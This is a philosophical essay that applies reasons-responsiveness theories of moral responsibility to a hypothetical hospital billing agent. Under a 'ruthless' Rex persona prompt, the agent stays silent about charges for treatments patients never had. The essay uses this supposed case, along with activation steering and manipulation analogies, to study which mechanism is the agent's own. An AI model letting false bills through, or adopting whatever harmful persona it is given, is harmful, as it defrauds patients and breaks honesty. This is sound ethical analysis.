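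Last month's silence looks like a rare lapse by a system that usually catches false charges if the mechanism is the weights, but it is what we should expect if the mechanism is the configuration. The pooled rate for the weights also depends on how often the hospital uses each prompt. If the hospital moved every account to C, that rate would fall to 5 per cent, and last month's silence would seem to come from a much less responsive mechanism, even though last month's run had not changed.

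Under Beebe's rule, the weights alone are too coarse a division, because changing the prompt changes the rate. The exact text of C is finer than the rule requires, because a rewording that leaves the rate at 5 per cent doesn't divide the kind. The rule therefore groups together rewordings with equal rates. But statistics alone would also put some very different prompts in that group, such as one that told the agent to flag one bill in twenty at random. To exclude that prompt, Beebe would have to say that the agent uses a different procedure under it, which we can't tell from the rates.

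A rate of 5 per cent might still be enough for weak reactivity. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 false charges under C and flags 50. If it flags even one of them because the patient never had the treatment, it has reacted to a sufficient reason. (If it also flags 5 per cent of genuine charges, it may not have flagged any for that reason.) Receptivity requires an understandable pattern, and agents with the same 5 per cent rate can differ in receptivity. If the 50 flagged charges are the largest, there may be such a pattern. If the agent flags a false charge of $41 but passes over one of $4,100, and nothing else explains the difference, it seems not to grasp the reason. If it notes the mismatch on nearly all 1,000 charges but flags only 50, its receptivity is good and its reactivity is poor.

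### Why the rule must leave the reasons out

The rule has a more basic problem, because the facts in the treatment record change the rate too. Suppose one false charge in sixteen is for $4,000 and the rest are for $40, and that under C the agent flags half of the large ones and 2 per cent of the small ones. Together these give the 5 per cent from before:

1/16 × 0.50 + 15/16 × 0.02 = 0.05

The size of the charge is therefore statistically relevant, and Beebe's rule would put $40 charges and $4,000 charges under different mechanisms. A tester who raised the charge to see whether a stronger reason would change Rex's decision would be testing a different mechanism. The rule would divide mechanisms in the same way for every fact that affects an agent's decisions. The better the agent responded to reasons, the more mechanisms it would have, and each would cover only cases in which the agent treats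 the reasons alike.

So the rule has to exempt the reasons being tested and divide mechanisms only by other factors. But to apply that exemption, we must already be able to tell a change of reason from a change of setting. Beebe's rule can't help us do this, because the probabilities change in both cases. It is still just as hard to classify an instruction such as "your employer forbids questioning charges", which is partly a fact and partly an order.

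Some factors that are neither reasons nor settings must also be excluded when dividing mechanisms. An account number is not a reason to flag a charge, but it identifies one bill and therefore one set of facts. Dividing runs by account number would therefore indirectly divide them by the exempted reasons.

### Classes that shrink until every rate is 0 or 1

Even without the problem about reasons, Dutant and Olsson prove that Beebe's rule makes reliability trivial. Any process that produced a true belief comes out perfectly reliable, if the rule selects a kind for it at all, and any process that produced a false one comes out perfectly unreliable. Their argument applies to the billing agent like this:

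1. Suppose that the rule selects a kind of mechanism, M, for a run in which the agent stayed silent.
2. Suppose also that the agent flags some of the false charges in M and lets others through, so that its rate is between 0 and 1.
3. Take the runs in M that ended in silence. Among these, the rate is 0.
4. That differs from the rate for M as a whole, so "ended in silence" is a statistically relevant factor and M is not homogeneous.
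5. But the rule selects only homogeneous kinds. So the rate for M must be 0 after all.

By the same reasoning, the mechanism behind a flagged charge has a rate of 1. If we accepted this, no silent agent would count as reactive, and nobody who ignored a sufficient reason would have had guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza developed their theory partly to avoid that result.

One can object that "ended in silence" is not a legitimate factor because it refers to the outcome. Dutant and Olsson point out that the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe was adapting, had already excluded such factors. In Salmon's example of drawing coloured balls from an urn, we may separate the draws that follow a red ball, but not the draws *of* a red ball, because we could identify those only by looking at the result. Beebe left this restriction out.

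Adding it back doesn't help with a language model at temperature zero. Suppose the agent handles four false charges under C, flags only the one on account 101, and does the same each time the tester repeats the runs. Its rate is 25 per cent. If we divide the runs by account number, the rate is 100 per cent for account 101 and 0 for the other three. The account number is in the context before the model produces any tokens, so Salmon would have to allow this division. When the context fixes the output, enough detail about the context always brings the rate to 0 or 100 per cent. Sampling at a higher temperature usually changes little, because the software generates its random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the context and seed together fix the output.

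Dutant and Olsson have a different objection to Salmon's restriction. They imagine Smith, who takes any tree with biggish leaves for a maple. His method is bad but often gives the right answer near maple trees. Since the description "near maple trees" doesn't depend on whether his belief is true, "Smith's method near maple trees" may be the relevant kind under the rule and count as reliable. Similarly, Rex might query every charge for a scan, whether or not the patient had one. In a clinic where most of the false charges were for scans, he would catch most of them without responding to the fact that makes them false. A tester can guard against this by measuring the difference between how often he queries false charges and how often he queries genuine ones, as in the crossed design.

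Two other repairs make the rule less sensitive. One counts a factor as relevant only if it moves the rate across a threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the rule would separate A from B and C, which would stay together at a pooled rate of 0.0625 / 0.20, or 31.25 per cent. The other ignores any factor that changes the rate by less than a set margin. Dutant and Olsson show that neither stops the collapse. The runs in M that ended with a flag have a rate of 1, and those that ended in silence have a rate of 0. Where M's rate is 31.25 per cent, the flagged runs are therefore on the other side of the threshold. The rate of any M with mixed results also differs from the rate of one of these two groups by at least 50 points, which is more than any sensible margin.

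They also show that the rule may fail to select a single kind. In an example modeled on theirs, a prompt may contain the Rex persona, an order not to question charges, both, or neither, and the agent flags false charges only when the prompt contains neither. A run with both belongs to "prompts with Rex" and to "prompts with the order". The agent never flags a false charge in either kind, so neither is divided further, and neither includes the other. (Merging them would require an either-or kind, which the example rules out.) I think this does less harm than the collapse, because the two kinds must have the same rate. They share the runs that have both features, and a homogeneous kind has the same rate as any of its parts. The hospital would therefore know how often the agent flags a false charge, even if it did not know which kind to call the mechanism.

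### Restricting what can divide a mechanism

The collapse depends on dividing mechanisms by factors such as "ended in silence" and "account 101", which are not settings. The argument fails if only settings can divide a mechanism. Under that rule (C), the rate in the temperature-zero example stays at 25 per cent, because the four accounts differ only in their facts and identifying details.

Even with the restriction, the rule divides too finely if it counts every difference in rate. Two rewordings of C will rarely give exactly the same rate, so almost every rewording would become a separate mechanism, and inconsistency would again never count against the agent. But the tester can now bring back the margin, because Dutant and Olsson's argument against it relied on sorting runs by their outcome, which the restriction to settings forbids. Neither repair is enough alone, but together they give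 a usable rule. The tester keeps the weights fixed and divides by a setting only when it changes the agent's response to reasons by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 10 points, two wordings of A that give 90 and 84 per cent would belong to one mechanism, and the difference would count against that mechanism.

The size of the margin is still a matter of choice. In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa doubts that there is a principled way to separate significant differences in reliability from insignificant ones. For the billing agent, the effect of harmless rewording is a reasonable minimum. A hospital that sets the margin before the trial at least can't adjust it for Rex afterward.

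Kampa accepts that Dutant and Olsson refuted Beebe's version and proposes a different rule. A narrower kind of process counts only if it differs from the broader one in the problem solved, the procedure used or the type of system that runs the procedure. In Kampa's example, a process has been used five times and produced three true beliefs and two false ones. Beebe's rule splits the five uses by outcome, but Kampa's keeps them together because whether a belief is true doesn't affect the problem, the procedure or the system. The process is therefore neither perfectly reliable nor perfectly unreliable.

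Kampa's rule is attractive for the billing agent because it depends on the process as well as the rates. A and C run on the same type of system. If the agent uses the same procedure under both and only its threshold differs, the rule would keep them together despite the gap between 90 and 5 per cent. To find out which procedure the agent uses, the tester would need evidence about the model's internal computation, which is much harder to get than rates.

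It is hard to say what problem the agent is solving. Under prompt A it might be checking a bill against a record, and under prompt C it might be collecting as much money as possible. Described that way, the two prompts produce different mechanisms before we have counted anything. But we could also say that the agent solves the same problem under every prompt, which is to do what its context calls for. Dutant and Olsson make the same complaint about Beebe's original condition. When Smith looks at a tree, he may be identifying its species or finding out whether there are maples nearby, and Beebe assumes that one of these is *the* problem.

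Kampa tries to make this more precise by treating a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs and a procedure as the function applied to the inputs. He distinguishes problems partly by their inputs, so a change in the surroundings, such as the light, can change the problem. For a language model, the system prompt and the treatment record are both inputs, so if a new prompt creates a new problem, it is hard to see why a new record doesn't. *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (Tolly 2019) argues that Kampa's rule either divides processes far too narrowly or fails to make clear what reliabilism implies, depending on how we interpret the rule.

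Dutant and Olsson also consider allowing only natural kinds, the kinds that appear in scientific laws. This would exclude "ended in silence". But different sciences divide the same process differently, and it is unclear why psychology's divisions should take priority over those of neuroscience or chemistry. Language models raise the same problem. An engineer may classify a run by its weights and prompt, an interpretability researcher by its circuit, and a psychologist by its persona, and these classifications may not match.

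### Choosing by purpose or by common sense

Perhaps no rule works for every inquiry. According to Dutant and Olsson, Mark Heller argued in 1995 that no fixed principle could select the right level of generality, because the right level varies with context. On this contextualist view, how finely to divide mechanisms depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

This works well for some purposes. A hospital deciding whether to put Rex on more accounts should consider runs under C and its rewordings, since those are the prompts it would use. A developer deciding whether the model needs more training should consider many prompts, including ones this hospital never wrote. The two can use different kinds of mechanism without disagreeing, because they are predicting different sets of runs.

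Blame is harder for a contextualist to handle, because if an agent can deserve blame at all, whether it deserves blame for a particular bill shouldn't depend on who is asking. Suppose the developer concludes that the agent was responsive when it let the charge through, and the patient concludes that it wasn't. A contextualist could say that both are right, given their purposes.

Even if judgments of responsibility have the same purpose for everyone, as the contextualist might reply, that purpose doesn't settle which mechanism to choose. Taylor quotes Fischer and Ravizza as saying that we select the natural mechanism "for the purposes of assessing guidance control and moral responsibility". But the defender of the weights and the defender of the configuration both want to assess responsibility, and they disagree about which mechanism that requires. Dutant and Olsson report that Conee and Feldman,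 as well as Alvin Goldman, doubt that context can always narrow the options to one.

*Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* appeals to common sense instead in its account of the relevant kinds. It also argues that responsibility requires much more control than Fischer and Ravizza demand, a level it calls regular reasons-responsiveness. This stricter standard would reduce the error from choosing too broad a mechanism, because one success under a remote prompt would no longer be enough, but it wouldn't eliminate the error. If the mechanism is the weights, its rate in the invented figures is 78.25 per cent. That might meet quite a demanding standard, and the silent agent under C would then count as acting from a responsive mechanism.

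Conee and Feldman point out that a single process tends to fall under several common-sense kinds. In Dutant and Olsson's example, a man reading a newspaper is also, more generally, reading. Under C, the billing agent might be checking a bill, following orders or playing a part. All three are ordinary descriptions of a clerk's work, but they would include different runs under A.

### Degrees of responsiveness

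These rules all sort scenarios into those that contain the mechanism and those that don't, so a small shift in the boundary can reverse a verdict. It might be better to let some scenarios count for more than others. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory in this direction, though their aim is to explain why some people are more responsible than others.

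Coates and Swenson compare two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't come. Marcia had depression and couldn't get herself off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both are weakly reactive, but Marcia seems less to blame. To explain this, Coates and Swenson find, for each friend, the possible scenario most similar to what actually happened in which the same mechanism responds to a sufficient reason to do otherwise. That scenario is close to what happened for Thomas but remote for Marcia, and the more remote it is, the less responsible the agent is.

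A tester can apply this to Rex by keeping prompt C in place and raising the false charge in steps. Rex is more reactive if he first flags the charge at $400 than if he first flags it at $4,000. The assistant under prompt A, which flags most $40 charges, is more reactive still. The hospital learns how reactive each one is, which is more useful than a pass or a fail.

If the mechanism is the weights, the prompt can also vary, so the tester has to decide how close two prompts are. Changing "ruthless" to "rigorous" alters one word but might completely change the agent's conduct. Coates and Swenson warn against measuring similarity by counting differences. Adding a blade of grass to a lawn hardly makes a scenario more remote, but briefly suspending gravity to save a falling climber does. They admit that what counts as a minor difference depends on context, so the contextualist's difficulty also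 arises here, in a milder form.

Their measure also depends on a single scenario, which is risky with language models. If 99 light rewordings of C leave Rex silent and one makes him speak up, the nearest success is very close, and he counts as highly reactive because of an accident of phrasing. An average that gives nearby prompts more weight would be steadier, although Coates and Swenson don't propose one. With weights of 1 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for A, the invented rates give

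(1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90) / 1.6 = 0.2125, or about 21 per cent

If A gets the same weight as B, the score rises to 35 per cent. Changing the weights moves the score gradually, whereas moving a boundary can raise it from 5 per cent to 78.

Receptivity also comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson describe Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, who have each robbed a shop. Both would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive. But Alexandra probably recognises a narrower range of moral reasons, and her pattern of recognition may be less intelligible. The tester could assess both range and pattern in Rex. His range is narrow if he drops a claim when the patient has already paid but never when she wasn't treated. His pattern is poor if he sees the problem with one untreated patient's bill but misses it in the next.

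Using degrees still requires a choice of mechanism. Coates and Swenson take Marcia's mechanism to be her *depressed* practical reasoning, so they keep the depression fixed. If they had fixed only her practical reasoning, a scenario in which she felt better that morning would count, and it might be quite close to what actually happened. They are less strict with Thomas, who they think would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy, although a change of mood gives him no new reason to keep his promise. They could reply that laziness passes in an afternoon, while depression persists and affects nearly everything a person does. By that standard, Rex's ruthlessness is more like depression, since it lasts as long as the prompt does and affects every bill. The tester should then keep the ruthlessness fixed and look for the smallest reason that would move him despite it.

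## Whether a prompted mechanism is the model's own

Suppose Rex does respond to reasons. Under prompt C he flags false charges of $400 and over because the patient never had the treatment, and the pattern makes sense. He still wouldn't have guidance control over letting the $40 charge through unless the mechanism that led him to do it was his own. It seems doubtful that it was, because his ruthlessness came from a prompt that somebody at the hospital wrote.

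### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which is mostly a matter of how they come to see themselves. Fischer says that moral education normally leads people to believe that their choices and movements affect the world, and that what they choose and do makes them fair targets for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. The theory also requires them to base these beliefs on appropriate evidence. A child who throws a ball through a neighbour's window and then meets the neighbour gets some evidence for both beliefs.

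People take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary practical reasoning, rather than for each action separately. That responsibility then covers whatever mechanisms of that kind lead them to do. So ownership, like responsiveness, needs a rule for when mechanisms count as the same. Suppose the assistant under prompt A has somehow taken responsibility for how it handles bills. If its mechanism is the weights, this covers the bills it sends as Rex under prompt C, because the same weights are running. If its mechanism is the configuration, this covers none of Rex's bills, and Rex would have to take responsibility separately.

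Alfred Mele objects to the requirement that agents see themselves as responsible. His example is Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that nobody is ever morally responsible but still cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Phil isn't responsible. They compare him to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where his boat goes. They say Phil's behaviour also lacks "self-engagement", though they admit that this is hard to argue for. The comparison seems weak, because Phil, unlike the sailor, still has control. It would also be odd if a company could free its model from all responsibility by training it to deny that it had any.

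### Judith and Mary

The ownership condition is most persuasive in cases like Judith's. Scientists secretly operate on her to implant a desire for violence, and she gives in to an extremely strong urge to hit a friend. She would have resisted for a good enough reason, such as saving the earth from nuclear annihilation, so her mechanism responds to reasons. Bratman concludes that she acted irresponsibly and is to blame. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe, because her choice wasn't really her own.

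Mary's case involves values instead of an urge. She has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly implants in her a coherent set of preferences that oppose it, including preferences about which of her desires to act on. Mary would change her mind again if she saw good reason to. Bratman imagines a similar operation on himself and suggests that the surgeon, although she did wrong, may still have produced a responsible agent. He thinks our verdict may depend on whether reasons come from a person's own aims, which the surgeon has altered, or hold independently of them. Fischer and Ravizza reply that, on either view, it matters how a person came to be connected to those reasons.

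They don't think the surgery excuses Mary or Judith permanently. Either may later take responsibility for her new mechanism, perhaps soon after the operation, and this might involve learning about the surgery and accepting its result. But Mary would use her new preferences to decide whether to accept them, so the surgeon has partly determined the answer. Her acceptance would count for more if it also drew on something the surgeon didn't change, such as her memory of why she used to disagree.

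The hospital would have the same trouble with Rex. If a tester asks him whether he stands by his ruthlessness, the prompt that made him ruthless will also shape his reply. The prompt would also influence his answer if she showed him how the assistant handled the same bill and asked him to defend the difference. But unlike Judith, who knew nothing of her operation, Rex has the text that changed his conduct in his context, so the model can take it into account.

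Fischer and Ravizza distinguish Fred, who is too afraid to leave his house, from Judith. Even if Fred isn't responsible for having his phobia, it may have developed in a way that makes the mechanism his. If they are right, an agent can own a mechanism without having chosen its own character. If ownership required that choice, a model could never own a mechanism, because training gave it whatever character it has.

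### Design at the start and manipulation later

According to Derk Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* (2014), Fischer draws a related distinction between initial design and direct manipulation. Fischer is answering the argument that determinism rules out responsibility because an agent manipulated into wrongdoing doesn't differ in any relevant way from anyone else in a deterministic world. He thinks an agent can still be responsible in cases of initial design, where someone arranges the beginning of the agent's life so that he will later act in a certain way. In direct manipulation, someone interferes around the time of the decision, and Fischer thinks the agent isn't responsible because he doesn't own the mechanism.

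De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, retell two of Mele's examples. In one, the goddess Diana creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. In the other, Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists replace her values overnight with those of a killer. The next morning she finds that murdering her neighbour fits her new values perfectly, and she does it. Fischer holds that Ernie is responsible for his act but that Sally isn't responsible for hers.

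For a language model, the classification depends on what we take the agent to be.

| Intervention | If the agent is the model | If the agent is the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training that first produces the assistant | Initial design | Initial design |
| Further training that makes an established assistant ruthless | Later manipulation | Initial design of every conversation that follows |
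| Prompt C at the start of a conversation | Later manipulation | Initial design |
| Prompt C added halfway through | Later manipulation | Later manipulation |
| A change to the activations during an answer | Later manipulation | Later manipulation |

If the agent is the model, an assistant already existed when the hospital wrote Rex, and prompt C resembles what the psychologists did to Sally. The prompt is milder, though, because it erases nothing and deleting it brings the assistant back. If the agent is the conversation, there was no earlier character to override, and Rex resembles Ernie.

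But even on that reading, Rex lacks Ernie's upbringing. Ernie has thirty years to learn what his choices lead to and how other people react to them, so he can take responsibility in the ordinary way, even though Diana knew how he would turn out. A billing conversation may last only seconds. Anything Rex has in place of an upbringing came from training, before anyone wrote his prompt, and it helps him only if his mechanism is of a kind that the training covers.

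### Buttons, bad moods and prompts

Pereboom doubts that ownership can separate direct manipulation from initial design. In his example, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum considers whether to kill White. This makes Plum's reasoning more selfish and guarantees that he decides to kill. Plum is often selfish anyway, and the button gives him no irresistible desire. Pereboom supposes that ensuring this decision takes at least 15 units of selfishness, and that the neuroscientists produce exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, ensuring the decision would have taken 16 units, so he would have spared White.

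Pereboom offers the pay rise as evidence that Plum's reasoning is responsive. It seems to be poor evidence, because a pay rise isn't a reason to spare someone's life. It is closer to a setting change, since Plum had just as much reason not to kill White before he heard the news. But Pereboom also stipulates that the same type of reasoning would have led Plum to refrain if his reasons had been different, so the example still works.

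Pereboom then argues that Plum owns his mechanism. When people behave badly because their team has lost, or generously because a journal has accepted their paper, we don't say they have stopped acting from their own practical reasoning. If a brief outside influence doesn't remove ownership in these cases, it shouldn't in Plum's either. Pereboom thinks Fischer and Ravizza generally avoid fitting mechanisms to the verdicts they want, but would risk doing so if they treated the button differently from the news.

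An experimenter could do almost the same to the billing agent by adding a persona direction to its activations at the lowest strength that stops it from flagging a $40 charge. The agent might still flag a $4,000 charge. If Pereboom is right, the altered mechanism is as much the model's own as the original was.

One way to resist this is to look at how the influence reaches the agent. On what De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views, Sally isn't responsible because her new values bypassed her capacity to assess them. Natalie, whose values change in the same way because of a strange electromagnetic storm, seems no more responsible than Sally, so a manipulator isn't essential. Similarly, whether Rex owns his mechanism wouldn't depend on whether a manager chose his prompt or a software fault loaded it.

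Bypassing someone's judgment can't by itself remove responsibility, because small influences bypass our judgment every day. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him about one extra urge to snack a day. He can always resist these urges, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to believe that Carl is responsible for the snacks he eats after ordinary urges but not for those he eats after the manipulator's. The size of the change must also matter, and the change in Sally is enormous.

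A system prompt bypasses less than the button does, because it reaches the model as text, by the same route as the treatment record. The model can refuse to follow it, whereas a direction added to the activations contains no request to refuse. But if a model adopts every persona it receives, however vile, the prompt affects it much as the button affects Plum. The hospital can check whether its model does this by trying prompts that the ordinary assistant ought to reject.

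In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff makes a stronger claim about cases like Plum's. He argues that direct manipulation changes the identity of the causal process it enters, and that the result isn't an exercise of intentional agency at all. On this view, when an experimenter steers the billing agent into silence, staying silent is not something the agent did. This is plausible while she is adjusting the steering strength by hand, but less clear for activation capping, which runs automatically and may be part of the system from the day the hospital installs it.

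### Whether a model can see itself as responsible

A model can produce the right sentences. Rex might write, "I sent that bill, and you have every right to be angry with me." But to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, such sentences would have to express beliefs that rest on evidence.

The model does receive some evidence of its effects, such as a tool result in its context confirming that it sent a bill. A tester could alter that result so that the log shows a separate program sending every bill, whatever the model writes. If the model then stops describing itself as the sender, its self-description depends on evidence about what it does. The tester could also send it both deserved and undeserved complaints. If it apologises as fully for an error it could not have detected as for one it ignored, it has probably learned to be polite rather than to judge when it deserves blame.

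Such results are harder to interpret because developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways. Some developers also publish documents on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, so OpenAI evidently intends them to stay in force when an operator gives the model a persona. But such a document states an aim, so the hospital can't use it to confirm that the limits hold when the model plays Rex.

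The same goes for a model's own assurances. A model trained to say that its values stay the same whatever character it plays might say so even if its conduct changed completely with the character. Observing what the model does under each combination of several prompts and several facts is a much better check than asking it.

Training needn't rule out a properly based belief, though. Children also learn to see themselves as responsible partly because adults want them to. And as Pereboom notes, Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge that somebody could deliberately cause an agent to meet the ownership conditions. But a child can revise her view of herself as she encounters new evidence over the years. What a model learns about its effects in one conversation doesn't change how it describes itself in the next, unless somebody saves the evidence or trains the model on it.

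It would help if researchers could read a model's beliefs from its activations, but Fleig-Goldstein thinks this will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's finding that probes for belief failed to generalise even to negated sentences. Work described earlier suggests that some representations of truth persist during role-play, but a belief that one is a fair target for blame is much more complicated than a belief about a fact.

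### Owned, responsive and still not in control

Ovenden argues in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) that an agent might lack control even if it met both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. He defends a counterexample in which someone acts intentionally, through a responsive process for which they have taken responsibility, yet doesn't seem to guide the action. Suppose a woman knowingly has a chip fitted to prevent akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. Whenever she is about to give in to temptation, the chip takes over and makes her do what she thinks best. She accepts the chip as part of how she acts, and what it makes her do varies with her reasons, but when it takes over, the chip seems to guide the action.

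Activation capping is a little like this chip, since it intervenes only when a model strays too far from the assistant. Suppose the billing agent flags a false charge only because the cap stopped it from turning into Rex. The assistant may approve of the flag, but without the cap it would have let the charge through. A defender of the theory could say the cap is part of the mechanism. This is easier to accept for a model that has never run without one than for a woman who made decisions for years before she had the chip.

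### Whether outputs can be commitments

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models own anything they produce. Leaving out a step about free will, the argument is this:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs states that are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
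3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet compares a model to a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet also argues that sampling doesn't turn an output into a choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result. Fischer could agree about sampling, since control doesn't depend on chance in his theory.

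The third premise needs more support than Keshet gives it. He says that correlations, rather than reasons-responsive control, govern a model's behaviour, as if the two were incompatible. But a learned correlation between untreated patients and flagged charges could be how a model responds to a reason. Whether it responds well depends on how it behaves when the facts and the wording change. Keshet also says that developers don't use sampling during training. This is true of pretraining, but some later training samples the model's own answers, including the form of context distillation that Ye and colleagues developed.

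Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. He observes that a model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either claim as binding. The billing agent could likewise write under A that nobody should pay for a treatment she never had, then defend the charge under C. If a clerk did this, she would be a hypocrite, and we could confront her with both statements and expect her to give one up. A tester can put both statements into Rex's context, and he may give one up too. But the weights are unchanged when the conversation ends, so the next Rex can defend the charge again. The commitment lasted as long as the agent did if the agent is the conversation, but if the agent is the model, it seems to have made no commitment at all.

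### Judging a system without finding its mechanism

Fleig-Goldstein also thinks that responsibility depends on commitment, but he believes AI systems could have commitments and that we could detect them without identifying the systems' mechanisms or mental states. On his view, being committed to a norm involves more than being disposed to follow it. A person can break a norm and still be committed to it if she is prepared to accept criticism and do better.

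Fleig-Goldstein's behavioural test looks for what he calls a meta-reflective capacity. A system has this capacity with respect to a goal if, when its internal limits change, it changes its cognitive strategy so that it still does as well as its resources allow. A tester might halve the tokens the billing agent has for working notes. If the agent is committed to accurate bills, it could check the largest charges first or pass the account to a member of staff. If it only has a habit of checking every line in order, it may run out of tokens halfway and send the bill with the remaining lines unchecked. Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by the limits under which the system stops making the best use of its resources.

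A hospital could run this test and would learn more from it than from asking Rex about his values. But the tester has to choose a goal first. Rex might adapt well to tighter limits in order to collect more money, which would show a strong commitment to the wrong goal. She also has to decide which system she is testing. An agent that shows a commitment to accurate bills under A may show none under C. The test doesn't determine whether that is one system with an unreliable commitment or two systems, only one of which has it, so avoiding talk of mechanisms doesn't solve the problem of sameness.

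On Fleig-Goldstein's account, a system that violates a norm it is committed to is, on the face of it, blameworthy, while one that violates the norm without that commitment is incompetent and not morally accountable. If prompt C removes the agent's commitment to accurate bills, the account also has the surprising implication that the more thoroughly the hospital corrupts the agent, the less the agent is to blame for the false charge.

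### The operator who wrote the prompt

Even if Rex doesn't own the mechanism behind the silence, someone can still be to blame for the bill. Patients would have good reason to object otherwise. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. Under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, Max, the drunk driver, is responsible through his earlier decision to drink. The hospital can be responsible in much the same way, through the decision to write Rex's prompt, which staff presumably made by ordinary reasoning of their own.

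Even if Rex did own his mechanism and was a responsible agent, the hospital would be no less to blame. De Marco and Cyr point out that even someone who thinks manipulation excuses its victim needn't think that one party can be more responsible only if the other is less so. For example, a manager who talks a clerk into sending false bills is no less to blame because the clerk could have refused.

How much the staff are to blame depends on what they could have expected. Whoever wrote prompt B told the agent not to question charges, so an agent following that instruction would stay silent about a false one. Whoever wrote prompt C may have wanted only a firmer tone. But testing the agent under prompt A would be a poor excuse, since the staff knew they were going to run it as Rex.

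De Marco and Cyr discuss Gideon Yaffe's view that a manipulator restricts someone's freedom by tracking how they respond to reasons and correcting them when they stray. A hospital would do this if it toughened the Rex prompt every time he flagged a charge. De Marco and Cyr reply that such monitoring can't be essential to the loss of freedom, because Sally seems just as unfree if the psychologists die as soon as they have changed her. That seems right about Sally, and it means that writing the prompt once and not monitoring Rex afterwards wouldn't restore his ownership of the mechanism. Monitoring still makes the hospital more to blame, because staff who remove each flag as it appears know what they are suppressing.

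The developer may share the blame if it told customers, without checking, that certain limits would hold under any persona. Within the hospital, it can become unclear who is responsible when a manager approves a "firm collector" and somebody later changes "firm" to "ruthless". To prevent that, the hospital could require new approval for any edit that changes how the agent responds to false charges by more than a preset margin.
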